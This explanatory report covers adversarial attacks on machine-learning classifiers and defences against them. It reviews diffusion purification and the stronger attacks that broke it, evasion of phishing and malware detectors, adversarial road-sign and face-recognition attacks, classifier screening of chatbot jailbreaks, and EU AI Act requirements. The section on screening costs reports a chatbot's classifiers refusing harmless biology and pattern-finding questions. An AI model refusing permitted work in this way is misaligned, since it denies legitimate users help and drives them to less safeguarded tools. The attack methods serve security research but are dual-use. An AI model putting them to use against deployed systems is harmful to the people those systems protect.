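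Compression can even make a classifier easier to fool, as Evans, Jandu and colleagues (April 2026) found in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*. On CIFAR-100, FGSM left a standard network with 23.4% accuracy on uncompressed images and 8.5% on images compressed before the attack, with similar visible distortion. They argue that compression discards information the classifier uses, which brings the boundaries between classes closer to the image, so a small change can cross one more easily.

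Compressing an image after an attack may remove the part of the change that carried it over a decision boundary, whereas compressing it beforehand gives the attacker an image that is already closer to one. Someone who uploads a picture to a service that compresses every upload has to attack before compression, so the result doesn't show that compression harms such a service. The result is relevant where someone can alter stored images after compression. Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the compression itself, since the network was trained on uncompressed images. With PGD on CIFAR-10, accuracy was zero either way.

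### Adding noise and then removing it

Diffusion models, which have also improved randomised smoothing, offer a more powerful way of cleaning images. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a simpler defence without a certificate, called DiffPure. It starts by mixing the possibly attacked image x with random noise z:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.

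A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The number α sets how much of the image remains after noise is added. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes attacked and unattacked images, as groups, steadily harder to tell apart. An intermediate amount works best, because too much noise also removes the content, and the diffusion model may then turn an image of a cat into one of a dog.

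For CIFAR-10, α is about 0.9, which gives the noise a typical size of about 40 levels per colour value, five times the usual limit of eight levels for an attacker. However, random changes mostly cancel along the attacker's chosen direction, as in the example of the ships and trucks. A full perturbation measured in that direction is about ten times the typical size of the noise. Noise alone can't hide the perturbation, so the defence depends on the diffusion model removing it as unnatural.

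On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had a reported clean accuracy of 89.0% and a robust accuracy of 70.6% under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design, without extra data, had a robust accuracy of 65.2%. DiffPure also seemed to resist many kinds of attack, since nobody had trained it against a particular one. In a test with slight spatial distortions of the image, it kept 55.0% accuracy, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against L∞ attacks.

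### Why the scores fell

An attacker needs a gradient through the whole process, but storing dozens of denoising steps takes more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation instead of storing the steps. Its gradient is accurate only if the numerical solution is accurate. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead removed the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so they could calculate the gradient directly. With PGD averaged over 20 random runs, this change alone lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%. *ADBM* (2024) describes a further improvement to the attack.

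| DiffPure on CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 70.6% | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 46.8% | 51.1% |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | not given | 45.8% |

Other purifiers did worse. One guides the diffusion model to keep its output close to the input, so that less of the content changes. Lee and Kim reduced its accuracy from 75.6% to 24.1%. It did better without the guidance, at 38.4%, probably because staying close to an attacked image preserves some of the attack.

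Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack is a poor test of these defences. It left DiffPure with 63.6% accuracy, almost 17 points more than their version of PGD did. Their improved purifier, which adds and removes noise eight times, reached 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That was about ten points below the best adversarially trained network of the same design, but on ImageNet the purifier slightly outperformed the adversarially trained networks they compared it with.

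In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) challenged the idea behind the defence by proving that gradient-based attacks act mainly on the diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attack, and not on the classifier. The attacker can steer the denoising towards an image of the wrong class. They also criticised tests that purify each attacked image only once, because a real attacker can resubmit it. They found that the defence collapsed when the attacker used accurate gradients and repeated submissions. Talluri adds that taking a majority vote over several purified copies did not prevent this.

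Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, reached a similar conclusion about resubmission. They also found that averaging gradients over random runs can weaken an attack, because different runs may require conflicting changes. Even Lee and Kim's lower figures may therefore have been too high.

### The 2026 repairs

*NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds much more noise than DiffPure and corrects the image during denoising to keep it neither too close to the input nor too far from it. The defence takes 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on a powerful data-centre chip, compared with 47 seconds for Lee and Kim's eight-round method. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet is 44.2% at 4/255.

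Nguyen and colleagues call this a record for adversarial training as well as purification. However, an adversarially trained model had reached 71.0% at the same budget in 2024, though with far more training images. The 44.2% was also measured with AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found too weak to test defences of this kind.

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the image using the diffusion model's estimates at two or three noise levels. Estimates from heavy noise supply the broad structure with less of the perturbation, and those from light noise restore detail. The best version scored 88.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 75.3% for the best adversarially trained classifier. But the attack in this test used an approximate gradient and only 20 steps, whereas Lee and Kim had used 200. When Wesego and Rooshenas attacked the two-level version with the full gradient, its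 accuracy fell from 88.3% to 71.1%.

A variant that also uses a learned model of typical perturbations did better, scoring 87.5% on 128 images against an attack using the full gradient. It scored 90.1% on 64 images against a low-frequency attack from Kassis and colleagues that reduced a version of DiffPure to zero. That attack makes smooth changes designed to look natural and doesn't keep within the usual norm limits. These are the most promising figures for any purifier, but the samples are small, and chance alone could move the 87.5% by about six points either way. The variant's performance may also depend on which attacks its designers used to train the perturbation model.

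Small samples are common because testing a purifier takes so much computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on a diffusion purifier that took two days on two data-centre chips to cover 64 images, with a budget eight times the usual one. The results also varied between runs, since the purifier sometimes caused errors on images the classifier would otherwise have got right.

### What they add to other defences

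Adding a defence doesn't always make a system more robust. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure improved an adversarially trained classifier, but Lee and Kim found the opposite with their stronger attack. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.0% alone and 58.2% when images were purified first. Purifying with more noise reduced this to 53.0%. The classifier had learned to resist small changes to real photographs, and purified images may differ enough from real ones that it loses some of that resistance. A team that combines defences therefore has to test them together.

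Purification also affects every ordinary input. The standard classifier that Wesego and Rooshenas used was right on 94.8% of unaltered images, about six percentage points more than DiffPure with a network of the same design. If DiffPure's robust accuracy is 46.8% and the standard classifier's is zero, purification reduces total errors only when attackers alter more than about 11% of inputs. Purification makes most sense for a team that can't retrain its classifier and can tolerate the delay.

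A detector is easier to justify when false alarms do little harm. In the example with a million inputs, the detector prevents 95 attacks but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. A bank that responds to an alarm by asking the customer for another photograph could easily meet that condition. If attackers adapt and the detector catches only 5% of them, that ratio rises to about 2,000, which a bank might still accept for large transfers. A detector is much harder to justify in a driverless car, because the car can't ask for another stop sign and ignoring a real one could be fatal.

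Human review can work well because these attacks change the input too little for a person to notice or be misled. A radiologist probably couldn't tell whether someone had altered a flagged scan by a few levels per pixel, but reading it afresh gives the right diagnosis either way. The hospital would have to pay for about 10,000 extra readings per million scans, and an attacker could add to the queue by submitting scans designed to trigger the detector. Monitoring repeated queries would help limit such submissions and make it harder to search for an adversarial example or resubmit one until it succeeds.

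## Do such attacks threaten systems in use?

Attacks on classifiers succeed far more often in the laboratory than against finished products. Real attackers do evade classifiers, but mostly with simple tricks. The best-known search for attackers who used gradients found none, but it dates from 2022 and the researchers don't regard it as proof that there are none.

### Spam and phishing

Spammers were evading filters long before deep learning. A linear filter adds up a weight for each word, so a spammer can misspell the words that count against a message, or add harmless ones, until the total falls below the threshold. The spammer doesn't need the filter's gradient to do this, because they can open an account with the email service and see which messages get through.

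A modern spam filter is harder to study in this way. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, such as long series of test queries. Every layer mixes machine learning with other methods, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. Because the result depends on several layers and is delayed, a spammer can't easily tell which change helped.

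To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that attackers had known for decades.

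This method would have missed the most successful attacks, because a page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would not have been among the uncertain ones.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The number of queries, which researchers normally use to measure the difficulty of an attack, is therefore a poor guide to the human effort involved.

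### Malware and network intrusion

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) studies transferred attacks on a malware detector in use, and considers the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. An attacker without gradients could still make random changes to a file, keep the most successful ones and repeat. The gradient mainly shows which changes are worth trying, so this attacker probably needs more attempts but can use much the same strategy.

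Attackers have less information and less freedom when the target is a network intrusion detector, which looks for signs of a break-in in network traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders can't see the detector's gradients and that its operators don't let them send test queries. The detector's measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, especially for detectors that keep changing. The most practical attacks on these systems are changes made without any knowledge of the model, so a network's owner should probably test those first.

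### Altered road signs

A change to a physical object has to survive printing, and still work from different distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, looked for a single change δ that would make a classifier give a stop sign the wrong class t in many different photographs. They wanted to

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ + P + E[L(f(x + T(M·δ)), t)].

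M is a mask that confines the change to chosen parts of the sign, and λ sets how much the size of the change matters. P is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. E is the average over photographs x taken in different conditions, T fits the change to the sign's position in each photograph, and L is the classifier's loss for class t.

Eykholt and colleagues made black and white stickers that looked like graffiti and stuck them on a real stop sign. They had white-box access to two classifiers, both of which they had built. The stickers fooled one classifier in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. They fooled the other in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the video frames.

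These classifiers only had to name a sign, but a car must first find it in the scene. In a follow-up, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, a standard object detector failed to recognise the altered stop signs in over 85% of the frames of a laboratory video.

Tests on commercial cars have had mixed results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, without access to the car's recognition model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They recreated three published attacks designed to hide a sign, including the stickers, and prepared each using two public detectors. They then drove each car past the altered signs three times.

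| Car | Signs it recognises | Attacks tried | Attacks that worked | Remembers a sign it can no longer see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 6 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Stop and speed limit | 12 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But those two hid the stop sign from the second car every time, so a low average doesn't mean every product is safe.

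Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason for the failures. Three of the cars needed to detect a sign for only one second to keep it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past it. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If there are 20 such moments and the attack works 95% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign on only about 36% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign needs to work only once, so with a 5% chance at each of 20 independent moments, it would succeed on about 64% of approaches.

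However, memory doesn't explain the differences in the table. The only car that was fooled has memory, while the only car without it resisted every attack. The attacks may have transferred badly to the cars' unknown models.

The test conditions were also limited. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign. At higher speeds a car has less time to detect a sign, which might make hiding it easier. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023 is doubtful because it includes every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands.

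### Driver assistance and robots

An error in one component may not affect the whole vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes research in which attacks made more than 70% of detections fail, yet could leave a complete driving system unaffected. The system's tracking, planning and control software can compensate for missed detections. The paper also cites an attack in which patches on the road made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

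Recent physical tests have mostly taken place in controlled conditions. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) attacked software that maps the road as a car drives, using a flashlight in one of the attacks. The tests took place on closed roads in an industrial park, with a team member ready to brake the car remotely. *Beyond Crash* (2026) aims to take control of where a car goes, but its physical test used only a small model car. These results show that the attacks can work in the physical world, but not how often they would work on public roads.

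Robots have many of the same weaknesses, since they also rely on cameras. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers on robots, vehicles and related systems. Of the 29 adversarial attacks on vision it lists, 20 assume white-box access, which an attacker is unlikely to have when the target is a commercial product.

### Faces and medical scans

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes how printed glasses frames that cost about 22 cents a pair fooled face recognisers. The researchers first showed that an attacker with white-box access could succeed every time by digitally changing the whole face by an average of 1.7 levels per pixel. Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure such a faint change. They therefore confined the change to the glasses, where it could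 be much stronger without looking out of place.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two networks that they had trained, one to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The glasses stopped the networks from recognising the wearer in at least 80% of photographs. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Of six attempts with randomly chosen targets, two worked in every photograph, two in about 88% and two in about 16%. When the networks accepted only matches above a confidence threshold, the two weakest impersonations never worked, but the two strongest still always did.

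Sharif and colleagues took all the photographs in a room without exterior windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera. This setup is a reasonable model of a door with a face scanner, but not of a street camera. They also tried to fool Face++, a commercial recogniser whose model they couldn't see, but only with digitally altered images.

The evidence on medical images is further from practice, because the experiments by Mouton and colleagues on tissue, retinas and chest X-rays used tiny images and networks they trained themselves, not a hospital's system. Outside the laboratory, an attacker would normally have to alter a scan between the scanner and the classifier. Anyone with that access could probably replace the scan or edit the patient's record instead, which would be easier and would also mislead doctors. A more plausible attacker is someone who supplies the images legitimately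 and gains from a false diagnosis, such as a clinic that bills for unnecessary treatment.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They argue that attackers have an economic reason to choose the easiest method that works. A phisher who can evade a detector with an old trick has no reason to build a substitute model. The researchers conclude that defenders should give priority to the most likely attacks. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise found that attackers of deployed systems have methods other than adversarial examples.

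Researchers have often neglected these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning among the 1,549 that the four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the papers they reviewed gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Published success rates can also be too optimistic. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that researchers have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks are less effective against real cloud services.

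This is a good argument for testing low-effort attacks first, and for valuing defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge. It is weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks don't happen, because victims may never notice a successful evasion and companies may not report the ones they find. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their paper, they answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated in May 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it relied on their work instead of a new search.

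The main reply is that worst-case tests can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. Eykholt and colleagues justify their white-box access partly by arguing that future defences need to account for powerful attackers. For example, after the field test on cars, Wang and colleagues could tell the manufacturer of the second car that two published attacks reliably hid stop signs from it.

Attacks may also become cheaper, because AI agents can already do some of the work of designing them, as AutoAdvExBench showed for defended image classifiers. If attackers prefer simple tricks mainly because gradient-based attacks need expert labour, cheaper labour should make attackers more willing to use them. A company whose product will stay in use for ten years therefore has more reason to plan for gradient-based attacks than one that can update its classifier every week.

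### When the input is text

No simple norm measures how much a text has changed, and an attacker may not need to keep the change small when the target is a chatbot. The attacker is often the user, who has nobody to hide the change from. A jailbreak, an attempt to make a chatbot give an answer its developer has prohibited, can therefore be as long and strange as the attacker likes. The main constraint is that the answer has to be useful.

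Developers now use classifiers to screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. *Exstill* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among those that have described such systems. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trains its own. Developers write a "constitution", which lists permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and prohibited ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generates examples of both kinds, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of attack. They use the results to train one classifier for the user's requests and another for the chatbot's answers.

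The second classifier runs while the chatbot is still writing. After each word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The user can therefore start reading immediately instead of waiting for a check at the end.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The set of attacks was fixed, so an attacker who adapts to the classifiers could do better. Testers have found ways past these safeguards, although doing so often makes the chatbot's answers worse.

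### What screening costs

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first version with its successor.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| The same, per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |

Most of the saving in compute comes from not running a demanding classifier on every conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a lighter classifier that reads everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a better one. The lighter classifier uses about a third as much compute. If running the better one on all traffic would take 100 units, the lighter one takes 33 and the better one takes 10 for its share of the traffic. The total is 43 units, and the lighter classifier uses 77% of it.

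The next step was to replace the lightweight classifier with a linear probe, which needs almost no extra computation. The probe uses internal values that a language model computes as it writes and would normally discard. It takes a weighted sum of these values to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The probe can flag far more conversations than the system will refuse, because the second stage checks flagged conversations before the system refuses any.

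Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the share of all traffic that the system flagged while running in the background. Some of those flags may have been correct, in which case the rate of false refusals is slightly lower.

More importantly, the figure is for a system that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Classifiers that cover more subjects can refuse many more requests. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and other subjects, and warned that they would catch some harmless requests. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company's estimate that the classifiers were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. One session can contain many requests, and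 some of the triggers were presumably justified, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%.

Average refusal rates can also hide much higher rates on particular tasks. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested Fable 5 on finding patterns in strings of zeros and ones. The cybersecurity classifier refused 16% of these harmless questions. On one part of the test, Fable 5 scored 99% on the questions it answered but 89% when refusals counted as errors. Sending refused questions to an older model raised the score to 92%. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused or rerouted some of their prompts.

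False refusals have been a particular problem for biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In September 2026, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* described a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer it, but its predecessor and four leading open-weight models all answered it. This is one example, chosen by a frustrated user, but it shows that false refusals can send legitimate users to models with fewer safeguards.

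Checking content can also delay answers. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs a slower check by a reasoning model, and sometimes runs that check separately so that users don't have to wait. A check that finishes after the user has received the answer can't block it, but the company can still suspend the user's account.

### Defences outside the model

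Sharma and colleagues compare layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are in different places. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets through, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. A second classifier trained on the same data therefore adds less protection than a different kind of check.

A car could compare the signs it sees with a stored map. A sticker on a 25 mph sign fools the camera but doesn't change the map, so the car can keep to the lower limit when the two disagree. Additional sensors help for the same reason, as long as one attack can't fool them all. Li and colleagues list the fragility of systems that combine several sensors among the problems researchers have overlooked.

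Limits on repeated attempts are easy to impose and can be very effective. Suppose an impersonator's glasses work 16% of the time and each attempt is independent. A door that locks after three failures lets the impersonator in 41% of the time, compared with 97% for a door that allows 20 attempts. Limits are much less useful against someone who first perfects the attack on a substitute model.

An operator can also charge for blocked requests. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic bills users for some requests that its classifiers block before the model responds, including those blocked by the biology classifier. This raises an attacker's costs, as Apruzzese and colleagues would recommend, but it also charges some innocent users for answers they never receive.

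Human review is practical when few cases need it. The phishing detector's 9,000 uncertain samples a month would take about 300 hours to check at two minutes each, which is manageable for a security company. Human review is not practical in a self-driving car, which must act before a person could check the classifier's output.

The designer can instead limit what a single classification can trigger. A bank can require a second form of identification for large transfers, so that fooling the face recogniser isn't enough to empty an account. A car can wait for several detections before it reacts to a sign, which makes a false sign less likely to work but also makes a real one easier to hide. Stopping whenever the system is uncertain can also be unsafe. *Beyond Crash* cites research in which seemingly harmless road conditions made cautious driving software stop and stay stopped, so an attacker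 could use this precaution to block traffic.

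## What do laws and standards require?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to protect high-risk AI systems against adversarial examples, but it sets no minimum level of protection. The requirement applies from December 2027 at the earliest, and the technical standards that should explain how to meet it are unfinished. In the United States, the standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework.

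### Which classifiers count as high-risk

The EU AI Act became law in 2024 and defines two kinds of high-risk system. The first is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys. The second is a system with a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, university admissions or law enforcement.

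Many well-known targets of adversarial attacks fall outside Article 15, which sets the Act's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. A spam filter is not high-risk, and neither is a bank's face check that only confirms that customers are who they claim to be. Cars are in a part of Annex I to which Article 15 doesn't apply directly. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the separate laws on such products are expected to adopt matching requirements later. A classifier that reads medical scans or picks out faces in a crowd would normally be high-risk.

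### The five paragraphs of Article 15

The current text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, has five paragraphs:

1. High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.
2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.
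3. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it.
4. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by having a backup. If a system keeps learning in use, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs distort its future inputs.
5. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

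Model poisoning means tampering with ready-made components a developer builds on. Confidentiality attacks extract private information from a model or its training data.

The fourth paragraph's rule on biased outputs concerns feedback loops. Suppose a system that reads scans detects disease in 90 of 100 patients who have it, and the hospital records the 10 it missed as healthy. If the system then learns from those records, it will become more likely to miss similar patients.

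The second paragraph names accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity, under which the Act covers adversarial examples. To be covered by the paragraph, a benchmark for attacks would have to count as one of the "other relevant performance metrics" it also mentions.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also leave a gap, because a clinic that alters its own patients' scans to bill for unnecessary treatment is an authorised user of the classifier. But the list of attacks in the fifth paragraph covers any input designed to cause a mistake, so the provider should probably plan for such attacks by authorised users too.

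### Three ways of dividing the subject

Leslie's four goals and Article 15 cover similar ground, but they classify attacks differently. Leslie includes resistance to an adversary in robustness. The Act uses robustness for accidents and cybersecurity for attacks, so it treats what researchers call adversarial robustness as cybersecurity.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace this to the drafting of the law. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, like Leslie's guide of the same year, included resistance to attack in robustness. The Commission moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the Act in 2021, although one of the Act's introductory recitals still uses the older meaning of robustness.

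The Act deals with bias in data in Article 10 and human oversight in Article 14. Leslie similarly separates safety from fairness, but includes ways of overriding some systems under safety. Under the Act, a high-risk system has to meet all of these articles, so its supplier has duties beyond the technical goals.

The Act's division isn't clean either. Article 15 covers one form of bias through its rule on feedback loops, and the documentation rules require providers to give accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used. These figures would show that a face recogniser often fails on one group, even if its average accuracy were good. To find such gaps, a provider may need to know people's ethnicity, and the amended Act allows providers to process such data where strictly necessary.

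NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The first includes accuracy and robustness, and the framework treats it as the basis for the others. "Safe" means the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, which is closer to how engineers use the word than to Leslie's definition.

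| Problem | Leslie | AI Act | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scanner makes a classifier less accurate | Accuracy and reliability | Robustness | Valid and reliable |
| An attacker alters a scan | Robustness | Cybersecurity | Secure and resilient |
| An attacker poisons the training data | Security and robustness | Cybersecurity | Secure and resilient |
| Errors fall mostly on one group | Fairness | Data governance, with accuracy reported by group | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
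| The system could injure someone | Social impact | Risk management | Safe |

A company that sells in both Europe and the United States has to explain what it means by "robust" if it uses the word in both markets, because the same test against adversarial examples belongs under cybersecurity in its European file and under "secure and resilient" in an American one.

### The timetable

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The original Act would have applied it to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that the standards and many national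 authorities were not ready.

If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. This exemption saves companies from having to redesign finished products, but an unchanged classifier becomes easier to fool as attacks improve. The exemption might also discourage a company from retraining an old classifier to resist attacks, if regulators would treat retraining as a significant change.

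For products under Annex I, the Commission can also limit parts of Article 15 where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so makers of AI that reads medical scans don't yet know exactly which rules will apply to them.

### What the wording leaves open

The Act does not make clear how robust a system has to be. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues read paragraph 4 as explaining what "appropriate" means for robustness. Since paragraph 5 requires systems only to be "resilient" against attacks, they conclude that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents than about attacks, because a provider can control accidents better.

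Their reading matters when the two aims conflict. Adversarial training, for example, can make a network much worse at recognising foggy images. A provider of an outdoor camera system who took the wording literally would have a reason to protect against fog first. However, the Act also calls for providers to balance its requirements against one another and allows some risk to remain, so the difference in wording may have little effect in practice.

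The Act also regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues think a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. This would let the provider count protections outside the classifier, such as a second sensor or a human check, but someone would have to work out how the components affect one another. A purifier can make an adversarially trained classifier easier to fool, for example, so adding up separate test results could mislead.

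Providers can choose their own accuracy metric, and this choice affects how robust a system appears. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy falls under attack, but reporting the size of the fall alone is not enough. A classifier that labels every scan "healthy" is perfectly robust by this measure, because no attack can change its answer, even though its recall (the share of diseased scans it finds) is zero. Nolte and colleagues want standards to specify how providers should choose a metric.

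The word "consistently" has no definition. One could measure how much accuracy varies over time, as Nolte and colleagues suggest, but some variation is due to chance. If a scan reader's true recall is 90%, its measured recall on 100 diseased scans will typically vary by about three percentage points. A result of 86% would therefore be weak evidence that its true recall had changed.

The Act requires technical and organisational measures for robustness but mentions only technical ones for cybersecurity. Few security specialists would leave out organisational measures such as limits on staff access and a procedure for responding to an attack.

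### The draft European standards

Technical standards are supposed to settle many of these questions. They are voluntary, but a provider who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has accepted and cited in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects on which it has requested standards. The original deadline for these standards was April 2025.

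The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, was published in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work. It does not specify how well a classifier must withstand attacks.

The draft standard most relevant to adversarial examples is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote it and sent it out for comment on 7 May 2026. The listing for CEN/CLC/JTC 21, *Artificial intelligence*, gives a planned publication date of January 2027. The draft describes ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five types of threat in Article 15. It also covers adversarial testing, including which attacks are relevant and what the tester assumes the attacker knows.

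The draft settles two of the problems Nolte and colleagues identified. It includes organisational measures and defines a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that an attacker exploits. Its definition of an adversarial example is less helpful because it requires a "small perturbation" without specifying a norm or a budget. A bright patch on a stop sign is not small in the L∞ norm, but it might still count as "model evasion", which the draft defines more broadly.

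The public part of the draft contains no numerical threshold, such as a minimum robust accuracy. The testing chapter's final clause, on acceptance criteria, is available only in the paid version and could set one. But a threshold would fit poorly with the rest of the approach, because CEN/CLC/JTC 21 accept that nobody can eliminate every cybersecurity risk and let a provider replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable if it can justify the alternative.

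Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind. According to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, DIN opened a project in May 2025 for a single European draft on both, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, that number belonged to a draft on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). In August, DIN opened new projects for separate standards on accuracy, EN 18229-4, and robustness, EN 18229-5. No threshold has appeared for either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as general guidance and requirements for every sector. This makes a single figure unlikely, since a recall of 90% might be excellent for one disease and unacceptable for another.

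*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticises this general approach, arguing that robustness has no meaning until someone specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable and under what changes, and that both depend on the use, the data and the model. It recommends adding layers of more specific standards beneath the general ones. Such layers would suit adversarial attacks better than one universal threshold, because a perturbation limit of 8/255 may be sensible for photographs but meaningless for text.

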